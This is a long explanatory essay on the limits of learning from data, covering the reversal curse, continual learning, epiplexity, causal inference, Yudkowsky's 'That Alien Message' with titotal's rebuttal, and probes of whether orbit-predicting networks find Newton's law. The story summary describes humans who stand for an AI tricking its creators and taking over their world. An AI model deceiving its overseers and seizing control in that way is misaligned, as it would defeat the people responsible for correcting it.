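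Something similar happens with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 per cent of a thousand celebrities, but when given those same parents, it could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. If the sentence about the mother is in the context, though, models answer the reversed question easily, so they are capable of the logic.

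This happens because training on a sentence of the form "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but nothing in that step makes A more probable after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple network trained on facts in one order gives every candidate answer to the reversed question the same score. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem would remain even after training on the entire internet, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

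Reversing a fact is not always a fair test, since all eagles are birds but not all birds are eagles. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only reversals that follow from the original fact. People also have trouble with order, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards, but someone who learns who composed a piece can normally also name the piece when given the composer.

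Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the curse. Golovneva and colleagues trained the model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which give no information about who is married to whom, and a small model's accuracy on reversals rose from almost zero to 50 per cent. Other methods hide words anywhere in the sentence and train the model to fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside small models trained in this way and found that a fact and its reverse had quite different internal patterns, as if the model had stored them as two separate facts. When they changed the training so that the model never had to predict A, its accuracy on reversals fell to zero. So a model may answer in both directions without having grasped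 that the two sentences describe one fact. However, the researchers looked only for simple, linear links between the two patterns and could have missed a more complicated one.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its context or by fine-tuning. On reversals of the invented celebrity facts, the model was almost perfect with the facts in context and almost always wrong after plain fine-tuning. They also tested it on a set of connected facts about 110 made-up categories, such as "gruds are a type of abmes". On reversals of these facts, the model did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning alone, probably because other facts in the set also supported the answer.

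They then had a model read the training material in context and write out what followed from it, including rephrasings, reversals and links between documents. After fine-tuning on this enlarged set, Gemini matched or beat its in-context performance on many of the tests. Everything in the added sentences already followed from the originals. A student who works through the consequences of a chapter before an exam does much the same. Questions about categories for which the training text gave only one fact stayed hard.

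### Why new learning can overwrite old

Training a network on new data can make it worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many different things, so a change that improves one answer can spoil another. Suppose a tiny model predicts days in hospital by adding *a* if the patient has a fever and *b* if the patient has a rash. It learned *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 from patients with both symptoms, who stay two days. Then the hospital trains it on new patients who have only a fever and stay three days. Training raises *a* to 3 but doesn't change *b*, because none of the new patients has a rash. The model now predicts four days for patients with both symptoms, instead of two. The weights *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would fit both groups, but the model didn't learn them because the new training data left out the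 old patients.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, survey the remedies. Replay mixes old examples in with the new, and in the hospital example it would find the weights that fit both groups. When the old data are gone, developers can instead penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. One such method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

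where wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. In the example this would give only a compromise, with *a* somewhere between 1 and 3. Other methods give each task its own part of the network. Hou and colleagues also report that models forget less when they train on their own attempts than when they train on text from elsewhere, which tends to pull them further from what they already do.

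Forgetting is milder in realistic conditions than the older literature suggested. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models further on web pages collected after their original training ended. Five of the six improved on questions about recent news, five improved on questions about older news, and average scores on thirteen general tests barely changed. Training on 6 billion carefully chosen tokens worked as well as training on a broader set of 40 billion.

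But the averages don't show how many individual answers changed. On true-or-false questions about recent events, the model that improved most, OLMo2-7B, corrected its answers to 25.3 per cent of the questions but got 13.1 per cent wrong that it had previously answered correctly. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 16 and 14.2 per cent. Guessing explains some of these changes, since a coin toss gets half of such questions right, but a hospital would want to know which correct answers about drug doses a model had lost. Replay also contributed to the good average, because well over half of the pages came from addresses that earlier web collections had already visited.

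Continual learning is already useful in narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data, covering 25 product configurations, to predict when machines would need maintenance. Models that learned continually cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. In this setting, it is clear what the model has to predict, and its predictions can eventually be checked against what happens to the machines.

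### Does the missing ability hold AI back?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for his production work, and found that the models didn't improve with practice as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from what the teacher wrote. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that AI companies were paying to build skills such as using a web browser or Excel into their models in advance, which would be pointless if a human-like learner were close.

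Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* collects responses from people in the industry. Sutskever agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Continual Learning in Transition*, published in August 2026, describes many partial methods but no settled way for a large model to retain what it learns from its daily work.

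Companies can more easily deploy memory outside the weights. The system writes notes or summaries, saves them, and puts them back into the context later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using their notes. Not all models use them well. In one example from the piece, two models had a note about an apple in memory. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up. Someone also has to make sure that the right lessons get into the notes. Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement* describes a hypothetical shop whose support system misjudges a claim for damaged goods. An employee corrects the case, but weeks later the system makes the same mistake with another customer.

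Notes resolve Patel's objection to the extent that the lesson can be put into words. The saxophone is a hard case because much of playing it can't be described that way. Capability scores kept rising through 2026 while deployed models mostly kept fixed weights, so the missing ability has clearly not stopped progress. Developers release new models every few months, and each can learn from what happened before its training ended. A model is likely to miss local knowledge that nobody sends to the developer, such as how the staff of one ward actually work.

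### When is more information worth having?

The belief that more data must help has a respectable basis in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff. If *s* is what the reasoner might observe and *a* is an action, then

E[maxₐ E(payoff | *a*, *s*)] ≥ maxₐ E(payoff | *a*).

A reasoner that looks at new data before picking the best action can expect to do at least as well as one that picks without looking, because after looking it can still do what it would have done anyway.

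Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth 100 and the other is empty. A blind choice is worth 50 on average. A signal that points to the correct box 80 per cent of the time raises this to 80, while a useless signal leaves it at 50. Accurate information can also be worth nothing if it doesn't change the choice. If a reasoner is already 90 per cent sure that the prize is in the left-hand box and the same signal points to the right-hand one, the chance that the prize is on the right rises only from 10 to about 31 per cent (0.08/0.26). The reasoner therefore takes the left-hand box whichever one the signal points to.

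Real readers don't meet these assumptions, because reading takes time. The 80 per cent signal adds 30 to the value of the choice, so if waiting for it lowers that value by more than 30, it is better to choose without it. A doctor whose patient may have a seizure in the next hour can't read every trial before deciding on treatment.

The theorem also assumes that the reasoner can ignore what doesn't help. Suppose the good signal arrives among nine useless ones, and the reasoner follows one at random because it can't tell them apart. The choice is then worth only 53 (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50). Models did worse than this in the long-context tests. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with documents than without them, and the models in LEAPS got worse at predicting players as they saw more of those players' games. An ideal reasoner would also have worked out everything that follows from what it already knows.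 The reversal curse shows that language models haven't, so a model may sometimes gain more from thinking through old material than from reading something new.

The reasoner calculates the theorem's expected payoff from its own beliefs. If it trusts a source to be right 80 per cent of the time and the source is right only 30 per cent of the time, it expects a payoff of 80 but gets 30 on average, which is worse than choosing at random. If it knew how bad the source was, it could always choose the opposite box and get 70 on average.

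## How much can be learned from data in principle?

Language models often fail to use information they already have. A better system would use more of it, but even a perfect one could learn only so much from a given body of data. Some of these limits disappear with more computing power, but others remain no matter how much is available.

### Processing can't add information about the source

The test result described earlier rules out four of eight equally likely conditions, so it carries one bit. A computer could translate the result into French or write a ten-page commentary on it, but a commentary based only on the result would carry at most one bit about what is wrong with the patient.

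Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. If *W* is the thing of interest, *X* is some data about it, and *Y* is anything computed from *X* alone, then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*),

where I(*X*; *W*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The rule holds however clever the processing is. A specialist's commentary may well be worth more than one bit, but only because the specialist also draws on medical knowledge that came from somewhere else.

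Developers find that synthetic data, which models write, makes models better, even though the rule seems to imply that such data is useless. A model computes its output from its weights and some random numbers, and its weights came from the original text. So its output can't carry more information about the world than the original text did.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is an even clearer puzzle. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. The rules and the learning procedure are both short. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. By this measure, the trained network contains hardly more information than the rules, the learning procedure and the random numbers used in training. But the network takes up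 megabytes, and it contains a great deal about openings, tactics and the value of pieces that nobody programmed into it.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the puzzle to both measures' assumption that the reader has unlimited computing power. Such a reader could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so it would have nothing left to learn. Real players can't do that much computation, so they have to learn by playing.

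### Structure and randomness for a limited reader

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a reader with a limited amount of computing time, *T*. The reader tries to describe some data *X* as briefly as possible, with the help of a program *P* that assigns a probability to everything the data might be. The description consists of the program itself, which takes |*P*| bits, and whatever the program fails to predict, which takes log₂(1/*P*(*X*)) bits. Among all the programs that run within the time limit, *P*\* is the one that makes the expected total shortest:

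*P*\* = the *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The shortest description then splits into two quantities:

S_T(*X*) = |*P*\*| and H_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)].

S_T is the epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure that this reader can learn from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this reader. Their sum is Wilkenfeld's formula, L(H) + L(D | H), with a time limit added.

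A page of random letters has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than one that gives every letter the same chance. A page that repeats "ab" has little of either. A page of working computer code has much more epiplexity, because predicting it well requires a program that captures how distant parts of the code depend on one another.

Encryption shows why the time limit matters. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit string, the string contains at most 256 bits of information in Shannon's sense, because a reader with unlimited time could try every seed, though no real reader could. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume, such a string looks almost entirely random and has almost no structure to a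 reader limited to feasible computation. So a short program can create something new to a limited reader, though in this case it is only apparent randomness.

Computation can create structure too, as Finzi and colleagues showed with cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each either on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 makes simple repeating patterns, and the models soon predicted them perfectly and had nothing more to learn. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 makes shapes that move and collide, and the models kept improving for as long as they trained. Each rule is a table of only eight entries, so the rules differ by a few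 bits at most, but the amount a model with limited computing power could learn from their output differed greatly.

### Reading epiplexity off a training curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. For each new piece of data *Zᵢ*, they compare the network's surprise just before it learned from that piece with the surprise of the finished network at the same piece, and add up the differences:

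|*P*| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/*Pᵢ*(*Zᵢ*) − log₂ 1/*P*_final(*Zᵢ*)].

On a graph of loss during training, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first billion tokens and then stays there, the area is a triangle of ½ × 7 × 10⁹ = 3.5 billion bits, or about 440 megabytes. The area is zero for random letters, because the loss never falls, and tiny for "ab" repeated, because the loss falls almost at once. The final loss alone is not enough to tell how much structure a network has absorbed, since two networks can end with the same loss after absorbing very different amounts.

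Finzi and colleagues call this a crude estimate. It is usually several times higher than the estimate from a slower, more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another generates. But the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

In a comparison of equally large collections, web text had the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail in the pixels, and even in the text, only a tiny fraction of the information was structure. The number of bits an AI has access to is therefore a poor guide to how much it can learn.

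### How a reader can learn more than the author put in

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce blocks that never change, patterns that blink, and "gliders" that move across the grid.

Someone with enough computing time can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead knowing only the rules, by applying them a thousand times. Someone with less time has to learn to recognise the different objects, how fast each one moves, and what happens when two of them collide. A program that does all this is longer than the rules, so the person with less time learns more structure than the rules contain.

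Finzi and colleagues found evidence of this effect in Rule 54, though they have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of it. When computing power was scarce, the best network predicted the final row directly, and it learned more structure the longer it trained. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured structure dropped sharply. That network had probably found the simple rule. The researchers don't expect this to happen with natural data. Someone could in principle predict a conversation by simulating every atom in the room, but no one will ever have enough computing power to do it.

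Sutskever's detective novel is a similar case. The author can pick the murderer first and then plant clues, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues to predict the name. Finzi and colleagues built small versions of this problem by generating data with a program and hiding part of its input. Networks learned to infer the hidden part, although the program contained no procedure for doing so. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that a predictor can surpass the people it learns from. But when the program was hard to run backwards, the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, so some things that a reader could infer in principle are out of reach in practice.

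The order of the data also affects how much a network learns, although it doesn't change the total information in Shannon's sense. Finzi and colleagues wrote out the same chess games in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the moves harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the game could have reached that position. Networks trained this way had a higher loss but absorbed more structure. They did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

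Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a new task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whatever that structure is about. A model could learn a great deal from Rule 54 without learning anything relevant to preeclampsia.

Epiplexity is consistent with the data processing inequality. Computation helps a learner with limited computing power work out what already follows from the data. Synthetic data can help in this way, for example when a model writes out the consequences of a document and then trains on them. AlphaZero could get everything it needed through computation because the rules of chess completely determine the result of every move. Medical records give only partial information about a patient, so if two accounts of a disease fit the records equally well, further computation on the records won't show which is right.

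### Two coins

Two simple worlds show how this can happen. In world A, someone tosses a fair coin, *X*, and a machine sets *Y* to match it. In world B, someone tosses *Y*, and the machine sets *X* to match.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| How the values arise | *X* is a fair coin, *Y* copies *X* | *Y* is a fair coin, *X* copies *Y* |
| What an observer records | both 0 half the time, both 1 half the time | both 0 half the time, both 1 half the time |
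| Chance that *Y* is 1 after someone sets *X* to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two worlds produce identical records but respond differently to an intervention. In world A, setting *X* also determines *Y*, whereas in world B, forcing *X* to be 1 breaks its connection to *Y*, which is still a coin toss.

More records don't help, because each record has a probability of 1/2 in both worlds, and a series of *n* records therefore has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ in both. A reader who starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely will still think so after a billion records. But a single experiment may show which world it is. If someone sets *X* to 1 and *Y* comes up 0, the world must be B. If *Y* comes up 1, the odds move to two to one in favour of A, and ten such results in a row make them 1,024 to one.

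Real records often contain more than this, such as the time of each event. If *X* always took its value before *Y*, that would rule out world B. But a hidden coin might have set *X* and then, a moment later, *Y*, and in that world too, changing *X* would not affect *Y*.

Suppose that everyone with a certain disease has a high level of some protein in the blood. If the protein causes the disease, a drug that removes the protein should help. If the disease raises the protein, or if something else causes both, the drug will be useless. A model could diagnose the disease perfectly from the protein without being able to tell which of these explanations is true. On Woodward's account of understanding, the model would therefore not understand the disease.

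### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three layers. The first, seeing, concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second, doing, concerns what an action would cause, such as whether aspirin will cure a headache. The third, imagining, concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

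In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every causal system, complete knowledge at one layer leaves questions open at the layer above. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between the layers of seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. Every system has a twin that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines how far an investigator must go beyond observation to tell such twins apart.

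Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented hospital to show how badly observation can mislead. Of the patients who receive a certain drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, and if it gave the drug to no one, 40 per cent would.

A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who does. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and the doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, so about three quarters of the patients who get it are resistant. The doctors are choosing well, but someone who saw only who took the drug and who survived might recommend it to everybody.

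The theorem doesn't mean that no one can ever learn about causes from observation, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. It means that the observations have to be combined with assumptions. Suppose the hospital had recorded who was resistant, and the analyst could assume that nothing else affected both the prescriptions and survival. Resistant patients survive 100 per cent of the time with the drug and 70 per cent without it. For the rest, the figures are 0 and 30 per cent. Weighting these by the size of each group gives

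with the drug: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

without it: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40,

which are the correct answers, and nobody has had to run an experiment. But the analyst can't check from the same records that nothing else was at work. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise note that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those for conclusions about associations.

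More computing power helped with chess and the Game of Life because the answer followed from the rules. It doesn't help here, because more than one causal system can fit the same records. A reader with unlimited time could list every system that fits and so learn exactly which questions the records leave open, but would still need an assumption or an experiment to answer them.

### Reading about other people's experiments

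Pearl concluded that machine learning systems trained on statistics are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations". His argument, which would apply to language models, is that a system that only fits its data stays at the layer of seeing, whatever it is trained to optimise.

But much of that text describes experiments. If a reader of the coin records found a trustworthy report that said "we set *X* to 1 and *Y* came up 0", it would settle the question in favour of world B. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point against Pearl, arguing that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads it. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, but it applies to a reader who has only observations, and a library also contains the results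 of millions of interventions.

A reader might also learn from these reports how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a small artificial system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert, in which D never affected E. The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the tests, discovered the link, and used it to get close to the best possible score. The network failed when it could only watch the system.

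In another version there were ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered in that round. The network learned to test only those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training. So it had learned something more general than the causal facts in the recordings.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar test on Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the model had to work out by experiment which property determined the reward. The researchers gave it four worked examples in its context, and the answer in each was one of the same two properties. The model could then identify the third property when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

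Explanations also supplied information missing from the data, as a trustworthy report about the coins would. In one set of training data, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when no single object stood out in all three properties, and the same held for colour and texture.

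These systems were small and tidy, with few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues also say that active learning is often better than passive learning, and that hidden common causes remain a problem for any learner, including human scientists. Their results counter the claim that a system trained on text can never get beyond the layer of seeing, but they don't show that the experiments needed to answer a particular question have already been run and written up. If they haven't, someone has to give an AI the means to run them, such as a computer for testing a program or a laboratory for testing a drug.

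### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim about how much a powerful mind could learn from very little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people on Earth have received a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and the flickering stops for ten years. Physicists and code-breakers work out that the grid may be a picture of a world with different physics from ours. Later grids turn out to be further frames of the same scene. Eventually humanity understands the senders well enough to trick them and take over their world. The humans stand for an AI, and the slow-witted aliens for the people who built it.

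Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third video frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might not yet be the leading theory, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

Yudkowsky grants that there is a limit to what can be learned from data, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. But twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and a single webcam image contains millions of bits before compression. To show how high the limit is, he points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. A hypothesis that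 takes *ℓ* bits to write down starts with a weight of about 2^(−*ℓ*), so simpler ones start with more weight, and the method then adjusts the weights as data arrive. No computer could carry it out in full. Human scientists plainly learn far less from their data than this limit allows.

It doesn't follow that three frames contain the particular information that a theory of gravity needs. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 by working out what a webcam could see. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law, they attract each other with a force of

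F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. If one pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the gravitational force between the two apples.

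In a video of two falling apples, both speed up towards the ground at the same rate, and nothing seems to attract anything else. Masses attracting each other could explain this, but only if there were an enormous body out of sight, about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. The ground might instead pull on all objects equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. A webcam also couldn't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because its strength changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

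Scientists measured these effects of gravity with equipment built for the purpose. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish detected the attraction between objects in a laboratory, using heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

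### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

Some of this dispute comes from two ways of reading Yudkowsky's sentence. If he means only that a superintelligence would have the theory on its list, he may well be right. Bernhard Riemann worked out the mathematics of curved space decades before Einstein used it, and a mind that could go through every fairly simple set of physical laws would eventually reach general relativity. But then the apple contributes very little, since such a mind could have listed the theory without seeing anything. titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's equations, and nobody would say it had deduced them.

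If he means that the frames would give a superintelligence good grounds to take the theory seriously, the apple's fall has to provide evidence for it. Suppose general relativity takes 500 more bits to write down than the rule that things near the ground accelerate downwards at a constant rate. Solomonoff induction then starts general relativity with 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of the simple rule. The frames can change that ratio only as far as the two theories predict different pixels. For a falling apple, the difference is far too small for a webcam to record, so the ratio hardly changes. The reader is in the same position as with the two coins, and the millions of other bits in the image do not help to distinguish the theories.

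Yudkowsky's defenders have two good replies. One is that general relativity might be less complicated than it seems. People find Newton's theory simpler partly because they learn it first. Einstein's equations might be about as short as Newton's to a mind as familiar with curved spaces as people are with flat ones. If so, general relativity wouldn't need much evidence to be worth considering. This weakens the argument from simplicity, but it doesn't provide a way to choose between the two theories.

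The other reply is that an image of a falling apple also shows shadows, colours and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. The scene includes an apple, grass and, by implication, somebody who built a camera, and most conceivable laws of physics would produce none of these. An observer who could work out which laws allow chemistry and life might narrow the possibilities a great deal before measuring any motion. Einstein reached general relativity largely by looking for laws that fitted together, and he was confident of it before the eclipse observations of 1919.

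But he was trying to fit together laws that others had established in laboratories, including those of electricity and magnetism. A webcam records only three broad bands of colour, and no one can recover from them the detailed spectrum that helped physicists discover how atoms work. A hypothesis about pixels must also describe the camera and everything in front of it. That description is probably far longer than the laws of physics, so shortening it slightly could outweigh the gain from a much better theory of gravity. The image might not even show a real apple. titotal's article included pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

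Nobody has tested the claim. One of the first readers of *That Alien Message* asked for a demonstration with a simplified learning program, and Yudkowsky answered that any AI capable of passing such a test would already be too dangerous to test. The story itself, though, includes a question that thinking alone can't settle. After ten years of work on the first grid, the cleverest people on Earth still can't decide between two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid, which take a little over two minutes to arrive, are enough to rule one out.

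An AI that had read everything would have far more to work with than one with three frames of video, including Cavendish's results, the measurements of Mercury and Einstein's own papers. titotal accepts that a real AI wouldn't be nearly so short of data, and that it could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did, but thinks it would still have needed the experiments. Similarly, Swanson got his idea about fish oil from reading, but there was little reason to believe it until a clinical trial supported it.

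## Does accurate prediction show that a system understands?

Kepler's laws, which include the rule that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, let astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately. But they don't explain why planets move that way, and they don't cover cannonballs or tides. Newton later explained all of these with his law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The two accounts predict nearly the same orbit as long as nothing disturbs the planet, but their predictions differ when something changes. If the Sun suddenly lost a quarter of its mass, Newton's law would give the planet's new path, while someone who only continued the old ellipse would get it wrong.

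People who infer understanding from accurate prediction assume that a good enough predictor must have found something like Newton's law. Researchers have tested this assumption using planetary motion.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They wrote the planets' positions as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It predicted extremely well, even for solar systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

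The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the network filled in the rest badly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. They did this for five random samples of its answers:

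| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | *F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the formulas may only show that no short formula fitted its answers well. The task was possible, because the same search recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities.

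### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces because force is an unfamiliar quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner that has seen only a few examples of a new task has to guess the rest, and its guesses show which differences between cases it treats as important. The probe has four steps:

1. The researcher picks a world model to test for, which assigns every input to a state. For a list of moves in a board game, the state is the position on the board.
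2. The researcher invents many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, for example by labelling each board 0 or 1 at random.
3. A separate copy of the network trains on each task, with about 100 examples.
4. The researcher compares the copies' answers on new inputs.

If the network has learned the world model, each copy should give the same answer to two inputs that share a state, and the copies should often give different answers to two inputs that don't. Writing *m*(*x*) for a copy's answer to input *x*, the two scores are

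same-state score = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *x* and *x*′ share a state)

different-state score = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *x* and *x*′ have different states),

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Orbits vary continuously, so for them the researchers measured how well one answer predicts another. The network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

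They also ran the probe on five types of network trained only on lists of moves from two simpler worlds. In one, a marker moves left and right along a line of five positions. The other is Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board.

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
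| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At least 99 per cent of the moves these networks predicted in Othello were legal, yet their scores fell well short of 1. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. That makes sense, because a network trained only to predict moves doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict the next one.

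But the same experiments show that the transformer trained on Othello had learned a good deal about the board, even if it didn't rely on the board when given only 100 examples of an arbitrary new task. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to identify which player had more discs, this transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other values. The prompt didn't say the numbers were forces. Most results were poor, although Newton's law appears in many of the texts these models learned from. Some errors may have been clerical, since each reply had to list 450 numbers. Developers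 have also released much stronger models since.

### Why the network missed Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a second team (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the orbit network's failure to how it received the data, starting with the coordinates. The original experiment had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are next to each other, so it has to learn this from the data.

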